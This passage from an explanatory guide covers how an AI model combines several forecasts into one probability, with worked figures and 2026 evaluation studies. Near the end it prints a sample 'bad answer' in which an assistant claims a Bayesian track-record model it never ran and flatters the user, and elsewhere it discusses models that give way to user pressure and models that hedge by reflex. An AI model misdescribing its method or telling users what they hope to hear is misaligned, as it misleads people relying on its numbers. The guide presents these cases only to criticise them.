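| Tiwari and colleagues, 4,974 questions, AI without search | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Alur and colleagues, 322 heavily traded markets at five dates each | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Alur and colleagues, 76 market questions from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |

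In the second row, the best combination gave the AI a weight of 33% and the market 67%. In the third, the AI's weight was 87%, and adding the market made the forecast slightly worse. With only 76 questions, though, the AI's weight could plausibly have been anywhere from 42% to 100%.

The weight on the assistant's own forecast should depend on the forecast it is combined with. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the models together got a weight of about 20% in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, and 3% in the quarter with the most. If a market is at 70% and a model is at 55%, a 20% weight on the model gives 67% and a 3% weight gives 69.6%. On Polymarket, the gain from adding the models was close to zero. The likely reason is that a large market's price already reflects most of the information in a model's forecast, although the study shows only a correlation.

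*TimeSeek* (2026) found that models performed best relative to the market when its price was near 50%, and worst when traders largely agreed. An assistant's disagreement with the market is therefore more likely to have merit when the price is 62% than when it is 97%.

The assistant's confidence is a poor guide to how much weight its own forecast should get. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, models' stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when they would beat the existing forecast. Their past performance relative to that forecast was a moderately useful predictor.

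### Forecasting before reading the list

If the assistant has already read the four forecasts, its own may largely repeat them. When Tiwari and colleagues showed models the existing forecast, the improvement from combining the two fell by about half. The assistant's forecast is more useful if it comes from a separate run that receives only the question, its definition and the date. If that run can search, it should avoid pages that show the market's price. Alur and colleagues did this by blocking the largest prediction-market sites. Otherwise, the assistant might find the 62% price and adopt it as its own forecast. Adding that forecast to the list would raise the market's weight from 25% to 40% without any new evidence.

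Showing a model other forecasts can still make its own more accurate. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues found that showing models the median human forecast improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. But the improved forecast can still be worse than the one the model was shown. When Alur and colleagues' system received the market price on the ForecastBench market questions, its score without search improved from 0.116 to 0.103 (lower is better), but repeating the price would have scored 0.096. With search, its score improved from 0.085 to 0.075, which was better than the price alone.

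Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that adding a human forecast to the prompt did not measurably improve how models updated their forecasts after reading news. They collected 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a later news item, asked models for a forecast before and after reading the news, and compared each change with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. The models' changes were generally too small. The models had only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and answered on a ten-point scale. The study measured agreement with human forecasters, not accuracy, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. But it suggests that an assistant may not make good use of a forecast in its prompt.

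*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* examines how models combine their own answers with ones they receive. In more than ten million trials, it gave twelve models suggested answers to problems in areas such as arithmetic, physics and genetics. The same suggestions could help weaker models and harm stronger ones. As an extreme example, a model that always adopts the answers of a source that is right 70% of the time will do better if its own accuracy is 50%, and worse if it is 90%.

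The study also measured how much of its original view a model keeps. On arithmetic problems, the models multiplied their original log-odds by a factor between 0.20 and 0.65 before adding the new evidence, whereas Bayes' rule requires adding it to the unreduced log-odds. With a factor of 0.4, a model that initially favoured its own answer by 9 to 1 would behave as if it had favoured it by only 2.4 to 1. In a set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a suggestion when asked to check it still adopted it at least 93% of the time. The problems had known answers, so the figures may not apply to forecasts. But an assistant that judges the columnist's 90% to be unfounded could still let it influence the final number.

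A formula avoids this problem, and it may also be more accurate than asking a model to weigh up the forecasts. Alur and colleagues compared several ways of combining ten forecasts from their own system:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model picks the best of the ten | 0.119 |
| Model reads all ten and gives its own number | 0.117 |
| Simple mean | 0.114 |
| Model searches for facts to settle disagreements, and replaces the mean only if highly confident | 0.113 |

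The researchers found that models gave too much weight to outliers when they read all ten forecasts. The last method improved on the mean only slightly, but it is sensible for a user's list too. The assistant can calculate the combined forecast first, then investigate why the sources disagree, and change the result only if it finds something substantial.

### Adding 55% to the forecast for the bill

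Suppose the assistant forecasts the bill in a separate run, with search, and gets 55%. It found no major news, but it thinks the legislature has too little time left before its recess. Adding this forecast as an equal fifth source gives it a weight of 20% and lowers the combined forecast from 70% to 67.5%. A weight of 50% would lower it to 63%.

For a general assistant that can search, 20% is a reasonable weight. It is below the 33% that Alur and colleagues' specialised system received against heavily traded markets, and equal to the highest average weight that Tiwari and colleagues' much weaker models received without search. The 50% weight would suit a specialised system with a good record on similar questions. The choice of weight makes no difference to a user who will sign a lease only if the bill's chance is above 60%, because the assistant's forecast would need a weight of about 69%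 to bring the combined forecast below that.

If the assistant disagrees because of a specific fact that the sources lacked, it should adjust their combined forecast for that fact rather than average in its own forecast. Suppose it learns that the committee has just postponed its vote, and it estimates that this halves the odds of passage. It should then halve the odds of the four sources' combined forecast, which lowers the probability from 70% to 54%. Adding a 55% forecast based on the postponement as a fifth source would lower it only to 67.5%, because the other four would still not account for the news. The assistant should not make both adjustments, since that would count the postponement twice.

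The assistant's own forecast is most useful when the user supplies few forecasts. If the user had supplied only the columnist's 90%, giving the assistant's 55% equal weight would lower the answer to 77%.

The main argument against including the forecast is that the user may not want it. Someone who has paid for four expert opinions might want to know what they imply together, and might plan to compare the result with the assistant's view later. Mixing the two would make that comparison impossible. The assistant should therefore include its forecast only when the user wants a best probability and the assistant has current evidence of its own, and it should tell the user when it does. If one of the user's forecasts comes from a heavily traded market and the assistant finds nothing new when it searches, leaving its own forecast out will reduce accuracy very little.

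## Giving the number honestly

To report its 70% estimate for the bill honestly, the assistant should give the number, make clear what kind of number it is, name the one or two judgments that moved it most, and mention what would change it. This can fit into two sentences.

A short label, such as "my estimate" or "the average of your four sources", is enough to show whether the number is a summary, a best probability or the result of a formula. The label also matters to people other than the user. If the user posts the 70% online as an AI forecast, someone else may add it to a list that already includes the market, the model, the analyst and the columnist, and so count those four sources twice.

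To find which judgments to mention, the assistant can change one at a time and recalculate. The forecast for the bill is 60% without the columnist, 80% without the analyst, 73% without the market, and 67% without the model. Averaging the probabilities instead of the log-odds also gives 67%. The reply should therefore mention the columnist or the analyst, and can leave out the choice of average unless the user asks.

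### What the developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, says the model should not convey more or less confidence than it has. If an assistant believes the chance of passing is 70%, writing either "almost certain to pass" or "it could go either way" would break this standard.

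They also want the model's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its answer. The model can explore freely while it thinks, so it may try three formulas and discard two, but its final reply must not contradict its completed reasoning. If it concluded that the columnist was repeating the statistical model's forecast and settled on 60%, it can't report 70% just because equal weights are easier to explain.

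Askell and colleagues distinguish a weak duty to volunteer information from a stronger duty not to deceive, so the assistant doesn't have to list every assumption. But it can still deceive through technically true statements or selective emphasis. "Three of your four sources think the bill will pass" is true, but it misleads if the assistant suspects that two of the three are really one source.

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. For a combined forecast, that includes the method used and the doubt over the columnist.

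The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), which covered uncertainty in more detail, told models to avoid expressing it in percentages unless the user or developer explicitly asked for them, as the user with the bill has done. Its rule of thumb was that models should communicate uncertainty whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does. The doubt about the columnist therefore matters to someone who will sign a lease only if the probability is above 65%, but hardly matters to someone whose threshold is 50%.

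OpenAI has since removed much of its detailed style guidance, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking is awkward to apply to forecasts. A 70% forecast that a bill will pass allows for failure three times in ten, so one failure doesn't make the forecast wrong or mean that the assistant should have stayed silent. The ranking works better for the factual claims in the reply, such as whether the columnist used the model.

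Both documents describe aims. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always meet theirs, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Refusals, ranges and decimals

An assistant that replies "nobody can predict what a legislature will do" leaves the user to decide without help, probably by falling back on the plain average or the most memorable forecast. Askell and colleagues call deliberately vague or noncommittal answers "epistemic cowardice" when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and consider them a breach of honesty. Declining is reasonable when a number would have no clear meaning, for instance because the sources use different deadlines and the assistant can't convert them. The assistant should then explain the problem and ask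 for the missing dates.

Giving a range can be a polite way of refusing to answer. "Between 35% and 90%" only repeats the lowest and highest forecasts, and it can't help someone whose threshold is 60%. The 2025 Model Spec recommended ranges for uncertain quantities, such as "100-150 species" for the large animals that went extinct in the last ice age. A true count of those species exists and might fall inside the range. But nobody will ever observe whether the bill's probability was between 35% and 90%, because the bill will either pass or fail.

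A range is more useful when each end has a condition, such as 60% if the columnist relied on the model and 70% if not. The assistant can still combine these into one number, which is 65% if it thinks the two cases are equally likely.

False precision is the opposite fault. A forecast of 68.37% implies that the assistant can distinguish it from 68.36%, but the inputs aren't precise enough for that. The columnist's 90% is probably a round number. If it could mean anything from 87.5% to 92.5%, log-odds pooling gives a result between 69% and 72%, even if the other three forecasts are exact.

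Rounding barely reduces accuracy. If the unrounded forecast is the correct probability, rounding it to the nearest 5% adds at most 0.0006 to the expected Brier score, less than a tenth of the gap between the mean and log-odds pooling on Metaculus questions. Near 0% or 100%, however, even rounding to whole percentages can badly distort decisions. At a probability of 0.4%, insurance against a $1 million loss is worth $4,000, but it would appear worthless if the probability were rounded to 0%, and worth $10,000 if it were rounded up to 1%. The assistant should keep one or two significant figures there.

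Decimals are fine in the result of a calculation. OpenAI marked "127 species" as a violation for the extinction question, but accepted an answer that put Paraguay's population at approximately 6,972,807, presumably because it attributed the figure to a named source, the website Worldometer. Similarly, 66.75% is a good answer when the user asks for the average of the four forecasts, but a poor one when the user asks how likely the bill is to pass.

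### Describing the method accurately

Suppose the assistant reads the four forecasts, decides that 68% feels right, and writes that it used log-odds pooling. The number is reasonable, but the description is false, and the user may rely on that description. If the market later rises from 62% to 75%, a user who believes the description will expect the forecast to rise to 73%. If they enter the original four numbers in a spreadsheet, they will get 70% instead of 68% and be unable to find the mistake.

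Only testing can show whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. But the assistant can avoid the simplest mismatch by calculating first, with code if possible, and then describing what it did. If it used judgment instead, it can say, "I weighed these informally, and the result is close to their average."

An assistant also misdescribes its number if it presents a bare average as a considered judgment. "Having weighed the evidence, I'd put this at 67%" suggests that the assistant checked the dates and definitions and considered whether the sources overlap. If it only averaged four numbers, it should call the result an average.

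The user supplied a 40% pass rate for comparable bills, but the log-odds average reflects that base rate only to the extent that the sources used it. Even a small claim, such as that the forecast "takes the base rate into account", can therefore be false.

### When the user's formula and the assistant's belief differ

A user who writes "average these for me" is asking for a calculation, so the assistant can answer 66.75% without believing that the bill has a 66.75% chance. Askell and colleagues allow this in two ways. Their honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which the model puts forward as true, but not to performative ones, which both sides know are not the model's own view. The rules also allow answers within a framework that is clear from context. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, and the user can always ask Claude whether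 it thinks tarot works.

An average of forecasts is a similar case, though people are more likely to mistake it for the assistant's own belief than they are to mistake a tarot reading for one. The assistant can prevent this by naming the calculation, as in "The average is 66.75%."

If the assistant's own estimate is quite different from the average, it should usually add a sentence saying so. For example, if it has read the column and found that the columnist relied on the model, it could write, "The average of the four is 66.75%. I'd put the actual chance nearer 60%, because the columnist's figure comes from the model you've already listed." The second sentence is essential if the user is about to sign a lease and is using 65% as the threshold. It is optional if the user is filling in a table of averages, and the assistant should leave it out if the user has asked for the figure alone and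 nothing depends on the difference.

The assistant shouldn't silently replace the average with 60%, even if 60% is the better forecast, because that would give the user a figure they didn't ask for. Similarly, Askell and colleagues write that if a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. In a passage of the October 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can raise considerations the user may have missed, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision.

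### Pressure from the user

Suppose the user replies, "I've already told my partner it's going through. Surely it's more like 80%?" The assistant could reach 80% by dropping the analyst's forecast, or 82% by extremizing from the base rate with a factor of 1.5. Either step could be right if the assistant had a reason for it, such as learning that the analyst had misread the bill, but the user's hopes are not a reason. A good check is whether the assistant would make the same change for a user who wanted the bill to fail.

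OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec states that the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The evidence view of forecasts leads to the same rule, since a user's hope that a bill will pass is not evidence if they would hope for it whether or not the bill was going to pass. But if the user reports that the committee chair has just endorsed the bill, which none of the sources knew about, that could triple the odds and raise the forecast from 70% to 88%. The assistant should then say that it raised the forecast because of the endorsement.

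An assistant that gives way by two points each time the user objects will have moved its forecast ten points, to 80%, after five objections, without having learned anything.

There is little evidence on how often models give in to users on forecasts. Anthropic's study of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, which the blogger Willison quotes, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

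Models can also overcorrect for sycophancy. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that recent models add caveats and minor disagreements by reflex, and wonders whether they do so to avoid sycophancy. This is one user's impression, but the same habit would be just as harmful in a forecast. If the user hopes for 70% and the assistant believes 70%, it should say 70%, because lowering the figure to 65% to seem independent would also be dishonest.

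### Whether one number is enough

People often object that a single number hides disagreement. Four sources that all gave 70% would produce the same combined forecast as the four on the user's list, which range from 35% to 90%. The simplest answer is for the assistant to give both the number and the range: "About 70%, though your sources range from 35% to 90%."

The spread matters most when the user can wait. Suppose the user gains $40,000 from the lease if the bill passes and loses $60,000 if it fails, so signing is worthwhile when the chance of passage is above 60%. At 70%, signing now is worth $10,000 on average, whether or not the sources agree. But wide disagreement suggests that one source may know something the others don't. If a call to the analyst is equally likely to move the forecast to 90% or to 50%, the user can sign in the first case, for an average gain of $30,000, and walk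 away in the second. Calling first is therefore worth $15,000 on average, $5,000 more than signing now.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that a probability can hide how much evidence there is, as well as the spread. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. A person who judges by the visible faces might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one face is known to have a star, and as many as four could have one. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility. The gap between them reflects ignorance about the hidden faces.

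Lohn applies this to the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability at 0.1% and a group of concerned experts at 25%. There are no past cases to count, so both groups relied on indirect evidence. The concerned group found the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction persuasive, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow.

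A single number is much more fragile here than it is for the bill. Linear pooling of the two groups' forecasts gives 12.6% and log-odds pooling gives 1.8%, a sevenfold difference. The 25% could also come either from experts who think they have all the relevant evidence and that a quarter of it points to catastrophe, or from experts who have almost no evidence, a quarter of which points that way. Lohn shows that the two groups could even see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it.

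Lohn then combines two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If neither has evidence against it and the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the remaining 85% and 80% instead represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2%. Another treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

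Multiplying the experts' odds gives 4.2% with a base rate of 50%, which is a strange starting point for a catastrophe. With a base rate of 10%, both experts' forecasts would be above it, and the rule for independent evidence would give 28%. Whichever method the assistant uses, the answer depends heavily on assumptions that neither expert has stated. Lohn acknowledges that the alternatives to probability can produce paradoxical results, and that experts may be no better at estimating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities.

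Belief and Plausibility also can't replace a probability when someone has to act. A user deciding whether to pay $100,000 to insure against a $1 million loss needs to know if the chance is above 10%, and a Belief of 3% with a Plausibility of 32% doesn't settle that. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, and also ask how strong the evidence for the event is and how strong the evidence against it is.

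An assistant asked to combine the two groups' forecasts could answer in the same way: "About 2%, but I wouldn't rely on that. One group said 0.1% and the other 25%, and a plain average would give 13%. Neither group had past cases to go on." The forecast for the bill needs less of a warning because legislatures often vote on similar bills.

### Three good answers and a bad one

The shortest good answer to "give me one number" is:

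> About 70%.

This suits a user who has asked for the figure and nothing else, or who needs to fill in a form. It commits to a number and doesn't pretend to more precision than the sources allow. Its weakness is that the user can't tell where the number came from or how easily it might change. Askell and colleagues warn against reading requests too literally, and give the example of someone who asks for "a word that means happy" and may want several to choose from. Most people who ask for one number would probably welcome one more sentence:

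> I think there's about a 70% chance that the bill passes by 30 June. That gives your four sources equal weight, though they range from 35% to 90%. If the columnist got the 90% from the statistical model, I'd lower my estimate to about 60%, so it's worth checking.

This is the best default. The first sentence gives the estimate, the method and the spread. The second gives a judgment that moves the forecast by ten points and a way for the user to check it. It also states an assumption the user can correct, so the assistant doesn't have to ask about it first.

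A user who wants to check the calculation, or who has a lot of money at stake, should get the full working:

> I estimate about a 70% chance that the bill passes by 30 June, based only on your four forecasts. I haven't searched for news or added a view of my own. I converted the forecasts to log-odds (0.49 for the market, 1.39 for the model, −0.62 for the analyst and 2.20 for the columnist), averaged them to get 0.86, and converted back. A plain average of the percentages would give 67%, so the formula matters less than which sources you trust. Without the columnist the estimate would be 60%, and without the analyst it would be 80%. I don't have a track record for any of them, so I weighted them equally and didn't move the result further from the 40% of similar bills that pass. News could change this quickly. If the committee postponed its vote, for example, I might halve the odds, lowering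 the forecast to about 54%.

The reply still gives the number first, so a user who reads only the first sentence has the answer. The user can check or dispute everything that follows. The reply mentions the base rate only to explain a step the assistant decided not to take.

The bad answer is shorter than the full working and sounds more authoritative:

> After weighing each source's track record in a Bayesian model, I estimate a 68.37% probability of passage. However, political outcomes are uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere between 35% and 90%. This is encouraging news for your new premises!

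The user supplied no track records and the assistant ran no Bayesian model. The decimals make the invented method look real, but none of the usual formulas produces 68.37%. The assistant commits to a number in the first sentence, then retreats to a range. It ends with what the user hopes to hear, without mentioning that the forecast falls to 60% if the columnist copied the model. Yet 68.37% is within two points of the good answers, so a score based only on accuracy would barely distinguish this answer from those.

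## Testing how a model combines forecasts

A single answer reveals little about how a model combines forecasts, because even an invented figure like 68.37% can be close to a careful estimate. Testers learn more by changing one thing in the prompt, such as a source's track record, and measuring how the answer changes. Several experiments from 2026 did this, and the mistakes they found are a good guide to what a test should include.

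### Impossible statistics among four estimates

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six language models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a quantity, such as the share of a company's customers who stay. Each model had to combine the four estimates into one. One source was an analyst, whose message came in several versions. In one, the analyst gave only a number. In others, the analyst also described a plausible method, with no statistics, valid statistics, or statistics that the analyst's study could not have produced. One of the impossible versions reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width.

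The researchers measured how far the merged estimate moved from the other sources towards the analyst:

influence = (merged estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

Suppose the analyst says 49% and the others average 82%. The analyst's influence is 0 if the merged estimate is 82%, 1 if it is 49%, and about 0.6 if it is 62%.

When the analyst was the only dissenter, adding valid statistics to the description of the method raised the analyst's influence. Adding impossible statistics raised it about 74% as much. Impossible statistics should not have raised it at all, and arguably should have lowered it, because they suggest that the analyst made a mistake or invented the figures.

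The models often caught these errors when they reviewed the analyst's message alone. They criticised every message in that test, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the specific flaw. Each of the six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They did worse on a marketing study that reported a p-value lower than its design allowed, and the best model caught that error 23% of the time.

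The pooled figure of 74% also combines scenarios with different results. In the customer scenario, the analyst's share of the total influence on Claude Opus 4.5's estimates was 60% when the analyst gave no statistics, 72% with valid statistics, and 60% with the impossible interval. The impossible interval therefore neither raised nor lowered the analyst's influence. In the marketing scenario, the impossible p-value raised the analyst's share from 66% to 80%, a slightly larger increase than valid statistics produced.

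An instruction to check each source's statistics for consistency lowered the analyst's influence on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about as much when the statistics were valid (0.17) as when they were impossible (0.15). Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce blanket scepticism. That seems slightly too strong for Opus, whose reductions were 0.05 for valid statistics and 0.24 for impossible ones. But a prompt that listed the exact errors to look for lowered even Opus's trust in valid statistics by 0.18. A test needs sound sources as well as flawed ones, because blanket scepticism would look like an improvement if every source were flawed.

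### Six reports with a known answer

Pradhan and Goley knew that impossible statistics deserved no credit, but there was no exact right answer for the merged estimates. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* used invented cases that have one. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact, a base rate of 25%, 50% or 75%, and two sources that issue three reports each. Every report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the dependence within each source, which is how strongly one report being right is correlated with another from the same source being right. At 0 the reports err independently, and at 1 they always agree. The prompt includes all these figures, so a short program can calculate the exact posterior.

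Suppose the base rate is 50% and all six reports are "yes". If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and together they raise the probability to 98%. If reports from the same source are completely dependent, the six count as only two, and the probability is 78%. With a dependence of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source count as 1.7 independent ones, and the probability is 89%.

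Four commercial models answered 2,976 such cases from a list of reports, with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the exact posterior. This squared distance equals the expected Brier score minus the best possible expected score, so it measures accuracy without the noise of actual outcomes. The table shows the results for cases where the reports' errors were independent.

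| Model | Error with the plain list | Error with the instruction | Answers matching the instruction, of 744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 727 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | 165 |

Opus and Sol answered almost perfectly without the instruction. When given it, they followed it in every case and so ignored two-thirds of the evidence. The resulting loss of 0.044 is about a third of the Brier score a perfect forecaster would get on these cases. Luna improved even though it rarely followed the instruction. Its answer matched the instructed one in 165 cases, but in nearly all of these the instructed answer happened to equal the base rate. Luna's original answers had stayed too close to the base rate, and the instruction moved them somewhat in the right direction.

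When the reports are completely dependent, the instruction is correct, and it reduced Haiku's error from 0.031 to 0.001. The same instruction can therefore help or harm, depending on the model and on how the reports arose. A test that checked only whether models followed the instruction would have ranked Opus and Sol first in the cases where the instruction harmed them most.

These cases are easier than a user's list because the prompt states the dependence as a number. In a later run, the researchers described it in words and withheld some of the other figures. Opus then came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. The other answers aren't necessarily mistakes, because the models no longer had the information needed to calculate the posterior. In another later run, the researchers told the models not to show their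 reasoning, and Haiku got 75 of 998 cases almost exactly right, down from 375. Testers should therefore use the same answer format that people will use with the model.

### Copied and regrouped text

A user's list seldom states how its sources depend on one another, and models may respond to the list's layout instead. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open-weight models the same 160 words of evidence for one side of a question, either as one record or as four. Splitting one source's words into four records raised the probability of the favoured answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging four sources' words into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

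Some of this effect came from the extra labels and headings that four records need. When both versions had six slots and the same length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points but kept the expected direction in all 16 comparisons.

The order of the records could matter even more. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with invented products. Presenting four independent records separately instead of merging them raised the favoured answer's probability by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 points in the reverse order. These effects average only about −4 points, so a test that reports only averages could miss a large order effect. The study measured the relative likelihood of two fixed answers, not a probability that the model stated, so the effects may not be the same size for forecasts.

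*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested how models respond to exact copies of a news report, using claims about invented people so that no model could already know the answer. The model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance.

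The researchers then added a note explaining that the three reports were reprints of one wire story. phi4 still accepted 82% of the claims, while Gemini accepted none, although it had accepted 64% after a single report. Three reprints are still worth one report, so Gemini's response looks like an overcorrection, but much of the effect came from forcing a choice between true and false. When the researchers allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini chose it for 89% of claims after a single report and for all of them after the note. This effect of forced choices is a good reason to ask models for probabilities.

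### A suite built from small changes

The bill example can serve as a template for a test suite, with invented names and dates so that the model can't recall the outcome. The table lists six changes to the prompt, and its figures assume equal-weight log-odds pooling, except that a source with a much better record gets double weight. If a model uses another sensible rule, its forecast should move in the same direction, though perhaps by a different amount.

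| Change to the prompt | Correct response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the sources | No change | 70% |
| Paste the column in twice | No change | 70% |
| Add a second columnist who gives 90% after separate reporting | Rise | 76% |
| Give the analyst a long and much better track record | Fall | 64% |
| Give that track record to the columnist instead | Rise | 76% |
| Ask for the probability that the bill fails | One minus the original answer | 30% |

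Pasting the column in twice adds another 90% to the list, and so does including an independent columnist. The correct answer is 70% with the duplicate and 76% with the independent columnist. A model that counts every 90% answers 76% both times, and one that treats every repeated 90% as a copy answers 70% both times, so a model should get credit only if it handles both versions correctly. A reworded copy of the column makes a useful third version. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Opus and Sol passed a test of this kind. They moved by the correct amount for a new report, and their answers differed by at most 0.0006 between a copy and a paraphrase.

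Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested how 13 models use track records. They gave the models two sources that disagreed, then swapped the sources' records of past accuracy and left the rest of the scenario unchanged. When asked directly, several models identified the source with the better record at least 99% of the time. Yet the swap reversed GPT-6 Sol's choice every time, shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 percentage points and had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's. Because the models had to pick one of two answers, the test can miss smaller responses, such as a fall in a model's probability from 80% to 60%.

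*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten checks, one of which asks a model for the probabilities of an event and its opposite. The probabilities that a bill passes and that it fails, for example, should sum to 100%. If they don't, a trader could make a certain profit by betting against both forecasts, and the paper measures inconsistency by the size of that profit. A model fails the check if the profit is at least as large as it would be for forecasts of 50% and 60%, so 70% for passing and 35% for failing is acceptable, but 70% and 40% is not. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they allow nearly six times the profit of 50% and 60%.

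Models with fewer such inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores. However, adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy some of the checks did not improve its accuracy or its results on the other checks. A model can also easily be consistent without any skill. For example, one that always answers 50% passes the opposite-event check perfectly.

These checks show whether an answer moves in the right direction, and invented cases with exact posteriors also show whether it moves far enough. The six-report cases state how reliable each report is, but *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes harder cases, in which the model has to infer a source's reliability from its track record.

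For example, suppose a source was right on 8 of 10 earlier questions, and every level of reliability was equally likely before anyone saw that record. The chance that its next report is right is then 9/12, or 75%. If the base rate is 40% and the source reports "yes", the odds triple and the probability rises to 67%. The test then continues in one of three ways:

- A copy of the report leaves the probability at 67%.
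- A new measurement by the same source that also says "yes" raises it to 83%.
- A new measurement by the same source that says "no" returns it to 40%.

The second "yes" multiplies the odds by 2.5 instead of 3 because both measurements depend on the same uncertain reliability. A model that treats them as independent would output 86%.

The suite should also include a few lists that no formula can handle. In one, two sources each hold half of a proof, like Pettigrew's historians. In another, one source's deadline is months later than the others', and the model should convert that forecast or ask about it before combining the forecasts.

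Testers should run every version several times because a model's answers vary from run to run. Alur and colleagues found single forecasts unstable enough to spoil benchmark results. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 3-point shift at two standard errors takes about 15 runs of each version. Detecting a 10-point shift takes two runs of each.

### How many real questions a test needs

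The suite also needs real questions, because invented cases can't show how well a model weighs forecasts from real markets and columnists. For each question, testers save the list of forecasts and the model's answer, wait for the outcome and calculate the Brier score. But outcomes are so noisy that testers can detect only large errors with a small set of questions.

Suppose the true probability is 70% on every question, and one model always answers 70% while another always answers 67%. When the event happens, the 70% forecast scores better by 0.0189. When it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores worse by 0.0411. Its average advantage is 0.7 × 0.0189 − 0.3 × 0.0411, or 0.0009. From question to question this advantage has a standard deviation of 0.0275, about 30 times its average. After n questions the standard error is 0.0275/√n, so the average advantage equals two standard errors when n is about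 3,700. The general formula is:

questions needed = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the true probability and d is the error of the worse forecast. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.03, this gives 3,733.

Even with that many questions, the better model has only about an even chance of leading by at least two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 7,500 questions. For the invented 68.37%, an even chance takes about 12,600 questions.

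The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they came in groups of ten about the same legislature, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in a group, telling 67% from 70% would take about 10,500 questions instead of 3,700.

Real questions are much better at catching large errors than small ones. If the truth is 70%, about 230 independent questions are enough to catch a model that extremizes to 82%, and 84 are enough for one that repeats the columnist's 90%. Testers can therefore use outcomes to look for serious misjudgments and exact posteriors to measure smaller ones, since comparison with an exact posterior shows a 3-point error in a single case, apart from the variation between runs.

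Tests with correlated questions also reward gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that forecasts political events in 2025 as of September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. A system that treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very badly if it is wrong, but if it is right it will probably beat every system that allowed for both results. The top scorer among many models is therefore likely to be one that gambled and got lucky. The paper suggests testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date.

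The mix of questions also affects the ranking. In another of their examples, half the questions have roughly even odds and half concern events with a 5% chance. A model that forecasts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% on every even-odds question has an average Brier score of 0.125. A model that gives 5% for every rare event but improves its score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, so it ranks higher. Testers who care about rare events should therefore report scores on them separately.

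### Whether the stated reasoning produced the number

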